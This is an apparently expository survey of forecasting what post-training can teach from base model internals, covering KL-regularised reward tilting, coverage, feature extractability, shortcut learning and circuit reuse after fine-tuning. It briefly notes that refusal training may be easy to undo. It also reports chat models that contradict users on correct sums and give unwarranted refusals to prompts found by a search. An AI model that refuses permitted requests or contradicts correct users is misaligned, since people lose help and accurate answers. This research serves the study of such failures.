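# Predicting what post-training can easily teach from base model internals

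## What it means to forecast post-training from a base model

Forecasting post-training from a base model means examining the model, including its internal workings, before post-training starts and predicting which behaviours will be easy to teach, which will last, and which will change only the model's style. A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because both patterns occur in text. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, a coding agent or a reasoner that checks its own steps. Some of these changes take a few hundred examples, others require thousands of processors, and some training produces unintended behaviour.

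Predicting the result of post-training before running it can save money. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two large models, puts the cost of a single stage of post-training at $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller. Small projects also risk wasting compute on runs that fail. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare provider that trains a general model on clinical data, spends hundreds of GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and ends up with a worse model than it started with. In the paper's illustration, ten candidate runs take about 30 GPU-hours in total, and screening out the bad ones in advance reduces this to 18.7.

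The other reason is safety, because a model may have abilities that it does not normally show but that a little training would bring out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists predicting such abilities among the field's unsolved problems.

### What there is to look at inside a model

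A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer reads this list and adds to the numbers in it. The running total is called the residual stream, and in the smaller Xiaomi model it has 4,096 numbers per token. The numbers at any point in the model are called its activations.

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition: a network can represent more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. A feature is a property represented in this way. If φ is its direction and h the activations, the projection φ·h roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*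 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must help to predict that a concept is present, and changing it must also change the model's behaviour.

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of connected components that compute something with those representations. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) together continue a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B C A B, the circuit raises the probability of C because C followed the earlier A B.

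Researchers use several tools to study and change a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Its training objective penalises both reconstruction error and the use of too many directions. A person or another model then has to work out what each direction represents. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely without changing the weights (the model's adjustable parameters).

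Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a useful predictor need not be a variable that the model uses. A feature could therefore forecast the result of training well without helping to produce it. Proving that a feature has a causal role also doesn't guarantee that it will forecast anything.

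### How post-training changes a model

Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, gives the model prompts with finished answers and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so people only have to choose between answers, not write an ideal one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common version, widens the gap in probability between the two answers, measuring each probability relative to the one the starting model gave that answer.

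In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader might be a set of software tests or a second model that stands in for human judgement. Xiaomi's runs draw 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts in every training step, or about 25,000 attempts. The system discards a prompt if all its attempts pass or all fail, because the update depends on score differences between attempts at the same prompt.

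Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict how much training changes the model, and a developer can combine them with any of these methods. LoRA freezes the original weights, adds a product BA of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix W, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

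### Cheap, robust and superficial

Calling a behaviour "easy to train in" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A behaviour is easy to teach if it takes few examples, few training steps or few changed weights. To measure this, a researcher trains the model repeatedly, increasing one of these quantities each time, and records the amount at which the behaviour first reaches a target level. That amount depends on the target, since a thousand examples may be enough to make a model follow instructions well but still leave it far short of its best possible score.

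A behaviour is robust if it holds on unfamiliar inputs and survives further training. Researchers can test the first with prompts unlike those in the training data, including prompts designed to break the behaviour. They can test the second separately by training the model on something else and counting the steps until the behaviour disappears. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to existing circuitry, and infer that training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo.

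A change is superficial if it affects when or how the model shows its abilities but not the abilities themselves. This is the hardest of the three to define precisely. The superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training selects a format for them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea measurable by using the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a certain score on a task. The program may contain training examples, an adapter or just a prompt, so the measure puts all of these on one scale.

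Some of the programs are very short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained Olmo3-32B scored below 30%, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of plain text) raised its score to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. Long programs don't support the same conclusion. The smaller SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, and a program that large could contain a new ability. The lengths are also upper bounds, since no procedure can prove in general that a shorter program does not exist.

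Whether a capability counts as superficial depends on the test. In 2025, Chen, Perin and colleagues proposed counting as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its output layer, and by that standard they judged mathematical reasoning to be more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that retraining the output layer yields neither short programs nor high scores, and that they saw no reason to limit superficiality to what a linear layer can reach. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, but what is easy to teach is not always superficial. A developer might teach a model a new telephone number with a handful of examples, and that change would not be superficial because the model did not know the number before.

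### Forecasts, explanations and starting points

A forecast is a prediction that researchers commit to before the training run, whereas much of the interpretability literature explains outcomes that are already known. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective, meaning that researchers take a finished model, work out its mechanism, and trace that mechanism back through checkpoints saved earlier in training. Such work can be excellent explanation, but it is weak evidence of predictive power, because an SAE may produce many thousands of features, and a researcher who already knows the outcome will usually find one that moved in the right direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat a correlation as weak support for a predictive claim when it comes from the same data that suggested the claim. For moderate support, they require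 the prediction to beat a relevant baseline on held-out data.

Some predictions fall between forecast and explanation because they use data from part of the training run. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) separates static information, which exists before training, from dynamic information such as early loss curves. Luo and colleagues use both: 14 measurements of the dataset and its fit to the model, plus 10 from a trial of 100 training steps. On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of their predictions fell within three percentage points of the true score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolates to 16,000. This forecasts the second half of the run, but requires half of the compute first.

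The word "base" is also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a base model because their training starts from it, although its makers had already post-trained it to follow instructions. "Starting checkpoint" is a clearer name for the model just before the run in question, whether or not that model is a base model in the strict sense. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, for instance, starts after "mid-training" on records of agents at work and a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

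A base model and its post-trained version can need very different amounts of information to reach their best score on a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 5 million bits to bring the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best GSM8K score, but for the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which may account for part of the gap. A forecast made from a post-trained checkpoint may therefore only reflect what an earlier round of post-training taught.

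### Why the starting model should matter at all

The simplest theory says nothing about features or circuits. Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and let r(x,y) be a reward. Developers often train for high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − β · KL(π‖π0)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Fix a prompt, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. What remains is that log π(y) equals log π0(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, or

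π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

An "exponential tilt" multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the tilt to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that DPO's training objective comes from the same form. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) uses it to reason about what a model will learn from a preference dataset.

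Suppose the reward is 1 when an answer shows some behaviour and 0 when it does not, and that β = 0.2. The odds of the behaviour then rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. If the starting model shows the behaviour once in a hundred answers, its odds go from 1:99 to about 1.5:1 and its probability from 0.01 to about 0.60, so most answers now show it. If the starting model shows it once in a million answers, the same reward and penalty raise its probability from 0.000001 to only about 0.00015, and a sample of a few hundred answers would probably still contain no examples.

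A developer could lower β, but it would have to fall to about 0.07 to bring the one-in-a-million behaviour up to even odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the starting model. Without that constraint, the model is more likely to lose other abilities.

Lowering the penalty does not remove a more practical obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model has sampled. A success with probability p takes on average 1/p attempts to appear, so a one-in-a-hundred behaviour takes a hundred attempts and a one-in-a-million behaviour takes a million. With 16 attempts at a prompt, the one-in-a-hundred behaviour appears at least once about 15% of the time. If the one-in-a-million behaviour is equally likely on every prompt, a batch of Xiaomi's size would contain a single success about once in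 40 steps.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this into a theorem about coverage, which is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the starting model to get a good one. They show that clever exploration can reduce the amount of feedback a learner needs, but that poor coverage still imposes a minimum amount of computation, capped at a value that depends on β. Fit to the data distribution, the usual measure of pretraining success, is not a safe substitute for coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse while this fit kept improving.

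Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids the wait for successes by supplying them, which raises p before reinforcement learning begins. Xiaomi gives a similar reason for its mid-training, which it says widens the range of solutions the model can discover later.

This already gives us a forecasting method that needs no interpretability. We can sample the starting model many times, count how often a behaviour occurs, and expect frequent behaviours to be easy to teach. A forecast from features or circuits is useful only if it is more accurate than this count or works where counting is impractical.

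Forecasts could improve on the formula, which describes the probabilities of outputs but not the internals that produce them. The formula also assumes that training reaches an ideal optimum, which a real run with limited steps, noisy updates and perhaps a low-rank adapter may not do. And its derivation treats each prompt separately, so a reward on one prompt implies nothing about any other. In a real network, prompts share weights, and training on one kind of input regularly changes behaviour on another. Two models could give the same answers with the same probabilities on every training prompt, yet behave differently on other prompts after the same training, because they computed those answers in different ways. The cases below test whether base model internals carry predictive information that output probabilities lack. If they do, it should show up in how training on some prompts changes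 behaviour on others.

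## Which of two features a fine-tuned model will rely on

Fine-tuning data often fits more than one rule. If two rules agree on every training example, the data cannot determine which one the model will use, and the two rules may give opposite answers on new inputs. Counting how often the starting model shows a behaviour doesn't tell us which property of the input will trigger that behaviour after training. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to predict this from the model itself.

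They began with a puzzling failure of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers typically adapted to a task by adding a small classifier and fine-tuning. One such task is natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the model was relying on word overlap, and in this example every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

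The shortcut usually works, since 90% of the MNLI training pairs with this kind of overlap are implications. Fine-tuning taught BERT the shortcut even though the other 10% contradict it and BERT represented the information needed for a better rule. A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy.

### Target and spurious features

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to two features. The target feature, t, always determines the correct label. The spurious feature, s, usually accompanies t in the training data but doesn't determine the label.

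One of their examples concerns the word "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts, such as under a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The feature t is whether "ever" appears in a context that permits it, and the feature s is whether the sentence contains a negation word. A model that relies on s will accept both sentences.

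Training examples with both features, or with neither, fit either rule. Only examples with s but not t contradict the shortcut. The s-only rate is the proportion of these examples in the training data, so a rate of 1% in a set of 2,000 sentences means 20 of them are s-only. The error on s-only test examples shows how much the trained model still relies on s.

### Measuring extractability

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a model can use a feature. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag assigned to the word at random. On the lowest layer, the probes predicted the random tags more accurately (96.3%) than the parts of speech (93.7%), even though random tags can only be memorised.

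Their alternative was to count the bits needed to communicate the labels. Suppose Alice has a set of inputs with yes-or-no labels, Bob has only the inputs, and both have agreed on a classifier and a training procedure. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, at one bit each. Both then train the classifier on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the classifier gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.014 bits for a probability of 0.99, one bit for 0.5, and 6.6 bits for 0.01. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat with a larger block until Bob has all the labels.

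For n₁ labels in the first block and K possible labels, the total is

MDL = n₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next. This is the prequential (sequentially predictive) form of minimum description length, or MDL. If the classifier learns a feature from a few examples, later labels cost almost nothing and the MDL is low. On the ELMo layer above, the genuine parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags 302, so the measure separated them correctly where accuracy did not.

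Lovering and colleagues call a feature more extractable when its MDL is lower. They hypothesize that the higher the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), the fewer s-only examples a model needs before it uses t.

### The synthetic test

In the first experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and the target feature was one of four rules. They started with 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, and replaced between 0% and 50% of them with s-only sequences.

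| Target feature | MDL(s), kilobits | MDL(t), kilobits | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the target feature was "contains the number 1", the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data (200 sequences) contradicted the shortcut. When the target was "first number equals last", it failed to learn to rely on the target alone, even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

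The result fits the hypothesis, but the MDL values for the harder rules show only that these rules are hard, not how much harder one is than another. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any learning takes 200 kilobits, and two of the rules required more than that. Lovering and colleagues traced the excess to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes. The experiment also compares one very easy target with three very hard ones, so it provides little evidence about targets of intermediate difficulty.

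### Twenty grammar tasks

The main experiment covered more of that range. Lovering and colleagues wrote simple grammars to generate English sentences for 20 fine-tuning datasets, each with its own pair of features. The target feature was always a rule of syntax, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious feature was simpler, such as the presence of particular words, sentence length or tense. Each dataset began with 2,000 sentences, so the lowest s-only rate above zero meant two sentences.

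They fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and, for comparison, a recurrent network that started from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. For every pair of features, they recorded the lowest s-only rate at which the model scored above 0.99 on the test set, then computed the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that pairs with more extractable targets always needed a lower rate.

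An appendix repeats the analysis using the area under the validation loss curve instead of MDL. It also gives the correlation for the extractability of the spurious feature alone.

| Model | MDL ratio | Loss-curve ratio | Loss curve, spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | −0.62 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | −0.53 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.47 |
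| GloVe network | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

For the pretrained models, the relationship holds under both measures. It also holds when the outcome is the average test score instead of the evidence needed. Lovering and colleagues report correlations between 0.57 and 0.83 for these models, but only 0.14 for the GloVe network. These correlations are positive because a higher score is better. The evidence that comparing the two features improves prediction is weaker. With MDL, the comparison usually predicted better than either feature alone, but with the loss-curve measure, the spurious feature alone predicted nearly as well as the comparison for every pretrained model except T5.

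When training included no s-only examples, the two features coincided perfectly, yet the models relied on t if it was easier to extract than s. The training data could not have produced this preference, so it must have come from the pretrained model or from the way fine-tuning works. Sampling the starting model could not have predicted it either, because that model had no trained classifier and so gave no meaningful answers.

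Lovering and colleagues measured extractability separately from the main training runs, but they didn't make a forecast in the strict sense, because they neither committed to a predicted rate for each dataset nor tested a fitted formula on held-out ones. The outcome could also take only seven values, because they tried seven s-only rates. Their result would help a developer rank feature pairs by risk, but not work out how many corrective examples to collect.

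### The same test with reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the pattern also holds when the model learns from scores instead of correct labels. They trained GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They started from a version already fine-tuned on film reviews rather than from the base model, which tended to write positive text.

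The model had to continue a review positively if the prompt contained the target feature and negatively if it did not. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. In one task, the target feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature was an "A" at the start. In another task, the target was a rating of at least six out of ten, and the spurious feature was the word "review". In the hardest task, the target was an even number of spaces in the opening tokens, and the spurious feature was a leading dash.

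With no s-only examples in training, the average reward on prompts that separated the features rose with the target's relative extractability. The most extractable targets needed no corrective evidence. The others needed more as extractability fell:

| Target | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | s-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rating of six or more | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.05 |
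| Even number of spaces | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.5 |

The evidence for this sequence has two weaknesses. The ratios for the film and rating tasks overlap within their margins of error, so their order could be due to chance. In the space-counting task, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when the s-only rate was high. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. This would earn full reward on s-only prompts without detecting either feature, so 0.5 may not be the rate at which the model learned to count spaces.

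Models that learned to ignore the shortcut s did not always learn the target feature t. On prompts with only t, which never appeared in training, more evidence against the shortcut clearly helped in the rating task but gave mixed results in the others. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. The replication therefore supports the broad claim that reinforcement learning favours easily extracted features, but three tasks are too few to establish a dose-response curve.

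### When the easy feature is the less accurate one

In these experiments, the target feature predicted the label perfectly. In real data, often no feature does, and a model can rely on an easier feature even when it is less accurate than a harder one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits that contained two features predictive of the label. The network could compute the easy feature with a single weighted sum, while the hard one required it to combine digits non-linearly. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

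Hermann and Lampinen also trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well. The networks relied more on colour than on shape, and more on shape than on texture. Colour was also the easiest property to read from the untrained networks with a linear probe, followed by shape and then texture. They therefore suggest analysing the untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features it might use.

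A more recent theory turns this trade-off into a number. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its training data. A rule has a fixed cost L, the bits needed to describe it, and a running cost D, the extra bits per example that it wastes through poor predictions. With N examples the total is L + N·D. A complex, accurate rule therefore overtakes a simple, inaccurate one when N reaches

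N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example, the switch should come at 10,000 examples.

The same accounting gives roughly the right answers for the synthetic task of Lovering and colleagues. At an s-only rate of 0.1%, a classifier that uses only the shortcut wastes about 0.01 bits per example, or 2.1 kilobits over 200,000 examples. Learning "contains the number 1" takes only 0.29 kilobits, so switching to that feature saves bits. At a rate of 50%, the waste grows to about 138 kilobits, but learning "first number equals last" takes 398, so keeping the shortcut uses fewer bits. The 398 figure includes the overfitting described earlier, so only the orders of magnitude are informative.

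Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks added. Across their configurations, the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch between features correlated with the observed size at 0.976. The theory also implies that more data can make a network less robust. With a moderate amount of data, a network relied on the digit's shape, which is the robust feature, but with much more data it switched to memorising watermarks that predicted the label only in the training environments.

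These networks were small and started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the description length of robust features, so that a model can learn them from less fine-tuning data. This would explain why a base model's internals matter, but their experiments don't test it.

### How much of the measurement is already training

Voita and Titov trained only the probe, but Lovering and colleagues updated the whole network while measuring MDL. Their extractability score therefore partly reflects a small fine-tuning run, so its success doesn't show that a researcher could have made the same prediction by inspecting the base model.

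The measurement of MDL(t) overlaps considerably with the outcome it is used to predict. In the grammar tasks, MDL(t) was measured by training the model to separate sentences with both features from s-only sentences. The main runs used the same two kinds of sentence, plus sentences with neither feature. Unsurprisingly, a model that learns this distinction quickly in one run also learns it from little evidence in another. But the measurement doesn't fully determine the outcome, because it trains the model on each feature separately, while the main runs put the features in competition. In the runs with no s-only examples, nothing in the data favored t over s.

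There is also a good argument for training the whole network, because how easily a feature can be extracted depends on the extraction method. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, compared several kinds of probe and found that the best one varied with the task and the representation. They warn against equating success with a linear probe with easy extraction, since a more flexible probe sometimes gives a simpler overall account of the data. If the aim is to forecast fine-tuning, the relevant method is fine-tuning itself, and a probe on the frozen model could miss features that become available after a slight change to the weights. However, this forecast requires several training runs and labelled examples of both features, so a developer can measure only a shortcut they already suspect.

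Judging a feature's importance by its prominence in the activations takes less work but is unreliable. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to predict an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. Both outputs were perfectly accurate, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the networks' activations. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so a feature may be prominent simply because the model learned it early.

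MDL has a further weakness as a forecast of what is cheap to teach, because it adds together what a model learns and what it never manages to predict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two by subtracting the cost that remains after training:

EDL = MDL − n · (test loss of the final model)

For n random labels, MDL grows in proportion to n, although there is nothing to learn. The excess description length, or EDL, stays near zero because the final model predicts new labels no better than chance. The huge MDLs in the synthetic experiment may therefore reflect both real and failed learning. Forecasters can't calculate EDL before training, because it depends on the final model's test loss.

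Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one, and they argue that MDL cannot do this cleanly. One of their toy models shows why bringing out an ability can take so little data. If pretraining has left only a few candidate rules, a single well-chosen example may rule out all but one. Their paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments on language models to a companion paper.

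### Shortcuts in current models

Word overlap still misleads classifiers trained on MNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for such shortcuts and estimates that overlap cues shift a classifier's predictions by 11 to 15 percentage points in both architectures tested. The loosest overlap cue, more than two shared words, appeared in 88.5% of the training examples.

Chat models pick up less obvious cues. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?", it said this was incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the wording triggered a habit of contradicting the user. They attribute this to developers assembling post-training data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, so that accidental regularities in a set become triggers for that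 behaviour.

Murray and colleagues searched for such failures in leading models of late 2025 and in Tülu 3, an open model. For several models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 75 prompts that the search produced led to unwarranted refusals, while for Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% did. Because the search selects for failures, these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. But the failures did recur when the researchers reworded prompts and sampled repeatedly, with failure rates generally staying in the tens of percent. They traced many of Tülu 3's failures to patterns in its supervised fine-tuning data that had survived later reinforcement learning.

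*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't require naming the features. The method trains a small proxy model for about a third of a pass through the data and classifies examples whose loss falls early as easy. Repeating the remaining examples more often in the main run lowered the final model's validation loss. Early loss plays much the same role here as extractability, but it sorts whole examples and cannot identify which shortcut a model will take.

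This recent work confirms that shortcuts persist in much larger models, but it examines finished models, training data or early losses. It doesn't test whether the relative extractability of two features in a modern base model predicts which one the model will rely on after post-training. Tülu 3 would suit such a test because its starting model, Llama 3.1, is open and its developers released all its training data. A researcher could measure how easily Llama 3.1 separates true statements from false ones and how easily it detects the question format that triggers the contradictions, then predict how many counterexamples the training data would need.

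## What fine-tuning does to circuits the model already has

Extractability indicates how quickly a model learns to use a property of its input, but not which components use that property or how training changes them. Circuit studies examine those components directly, and many conclude that fine-tuning strengthens circuits the model already has. This suggests that one could predict whether a behaviour will be easy to teach by looking for the relevant circuit in the base model. The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024), which traced one ability through a base model and three fine-tuned versions of it.

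### A circuit for tracking objects in boxes

Entity tracking is the ability to keep track of facts about the things a text mentions. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next token is "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the last sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the longest matching stretch of text and copying what follows.

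Llama-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, answers correctly 66% of the time. Prakash and colleagues found the circuit responsible by path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on a "noise" version with different boxes, objects and question. They then repeated the first run, but replaced what one component passes to another with the corresponding activations from the noise run. If the probability of the correct object is p_org before the replacement and p_patch after it, the connection's score is

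(p_patch − p_org) / p_org

A fall from 0.60 to 0.15 gives a score of −0.75, so that connection matters a great deal. A score near zero means the model hardly needs the connection for this task.

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the attention heads that most directly affect the answer, then the heads that feed those. This gave 90 heads in four groups. Removing those that contributed less than 1% left 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. To check that these were enough, they replaced the output of every other head with its average value. Accuracy stayed at 66%, whereas random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. They left all the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) in place, so the circuit covers how information moves between tokens but not everything the model computes.

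The four groups of heads work in sequence. The first group, at the earlier mention of Box F, collects information about that part of the list. The second, at the mention of Box F in the question, finds the position of the right object, and the third passes this position to the last token. The fourth group, the "value fetchers", uses the position to attend to "apple" and retrieve it.

Prakash and colleagues showed that the middle groups carry a position rather than a name. They copied activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. The receiving prompt puts a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z and ends with a question about Box X. The source prompt has three different boxes and ends with a question about the third, which holds a computer. If the copied activations carry the object's position, the model should now answer "cross", the third object in the receiving prompt.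 If they carry the object itself, it should answer "computer". About 70% of the heads in each middle group carried position. The role of the first group is less certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where those heads attend.

### What the fine-tuned versions kept

The three fine-tuned models all started from Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B learned from conversations users shared. Goat-7B learned arithmetic through a low-rank adapter, and FLoat-7B learned from the same arithmetic data with all its weights updated. Prakash and colleagues tested the original 72 heads in each model without adjusting the selection.

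| Model | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The last column makes reuse look almost complete because it includes the accuracy that Llama-7B had before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, and the original heads account for only 7 of them in Goat and 6 in FLoat. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new circuit search on these two models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The extra heads did the same jobs as the groups they joined, so the method of solving the task hadn't changed, but more than half of the heads in the larger circuits were not in the original.

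To locate the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching copies activations between two prompts in one model. The cross-model version runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copies the output of chosen heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and copying the output of the heads that pass on the position gave a smaller but substantial gain. The base model could evidently still use the fine-tuned model's activations, even though training could have changed how those activations encode information.

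This locates the improvement only roughly, because the value fetchers come last in the circuit and their output already includes the benefit of any better information they received. The gain from the position heads suggests that part of the improvement arose earlier. Prakash and colleagues studied only one task and three fine-tuned models, and they say that more tasks and models would be needed to know whether such reuse is typical.

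### Wrappers and revival

Researchers have to infer the original mechanism in Llama-7B. Jain, Kirk and colleagues avoided this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) by using models whose abilities they knew by construction. Some were transformers whose weights came from Tracr, which compiles a short program, such as one that counts a certain token, into a network.

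Fine-tuning rarely altered the original ability. It usually added what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a small transformation on top of the old mechanism that changes the model's output. Deleting a few weights or neurons could bring back an ability that seemed, from the model's output, to be gone.

Fine-tuning the model again on data that called for its hidden abilities revived them within a few gradient steps. If the first round of fine-tuning had erased them, relearning them should have taken about as long as learning them for the first time. A wrapper is therefore a superficial change, whereas the arithmetic-trained Llamas became better at tracking objects.

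The wrapper result applies when the original ability is relevant to the new task and needs only a small adjustment. If pretraining has left no useful ability, fine-tuning has to change the model's mechanism or build another.

An idealised model in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) helps to explain how behaviour can change so much while the inside stays the same. In this model, pretraining has fixed an encoder that assigns each kind of context h its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Fine-tuning can change only the output layer. Let π_h be how often context h occurs in the fine-tuning data, p_h the model's current probabilities for the next token, and q_h the probabilities in the data. Differentiating the training loss shows that one small step changes the model's scores for that context in proportion to

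π_h · (q_h − p_h)

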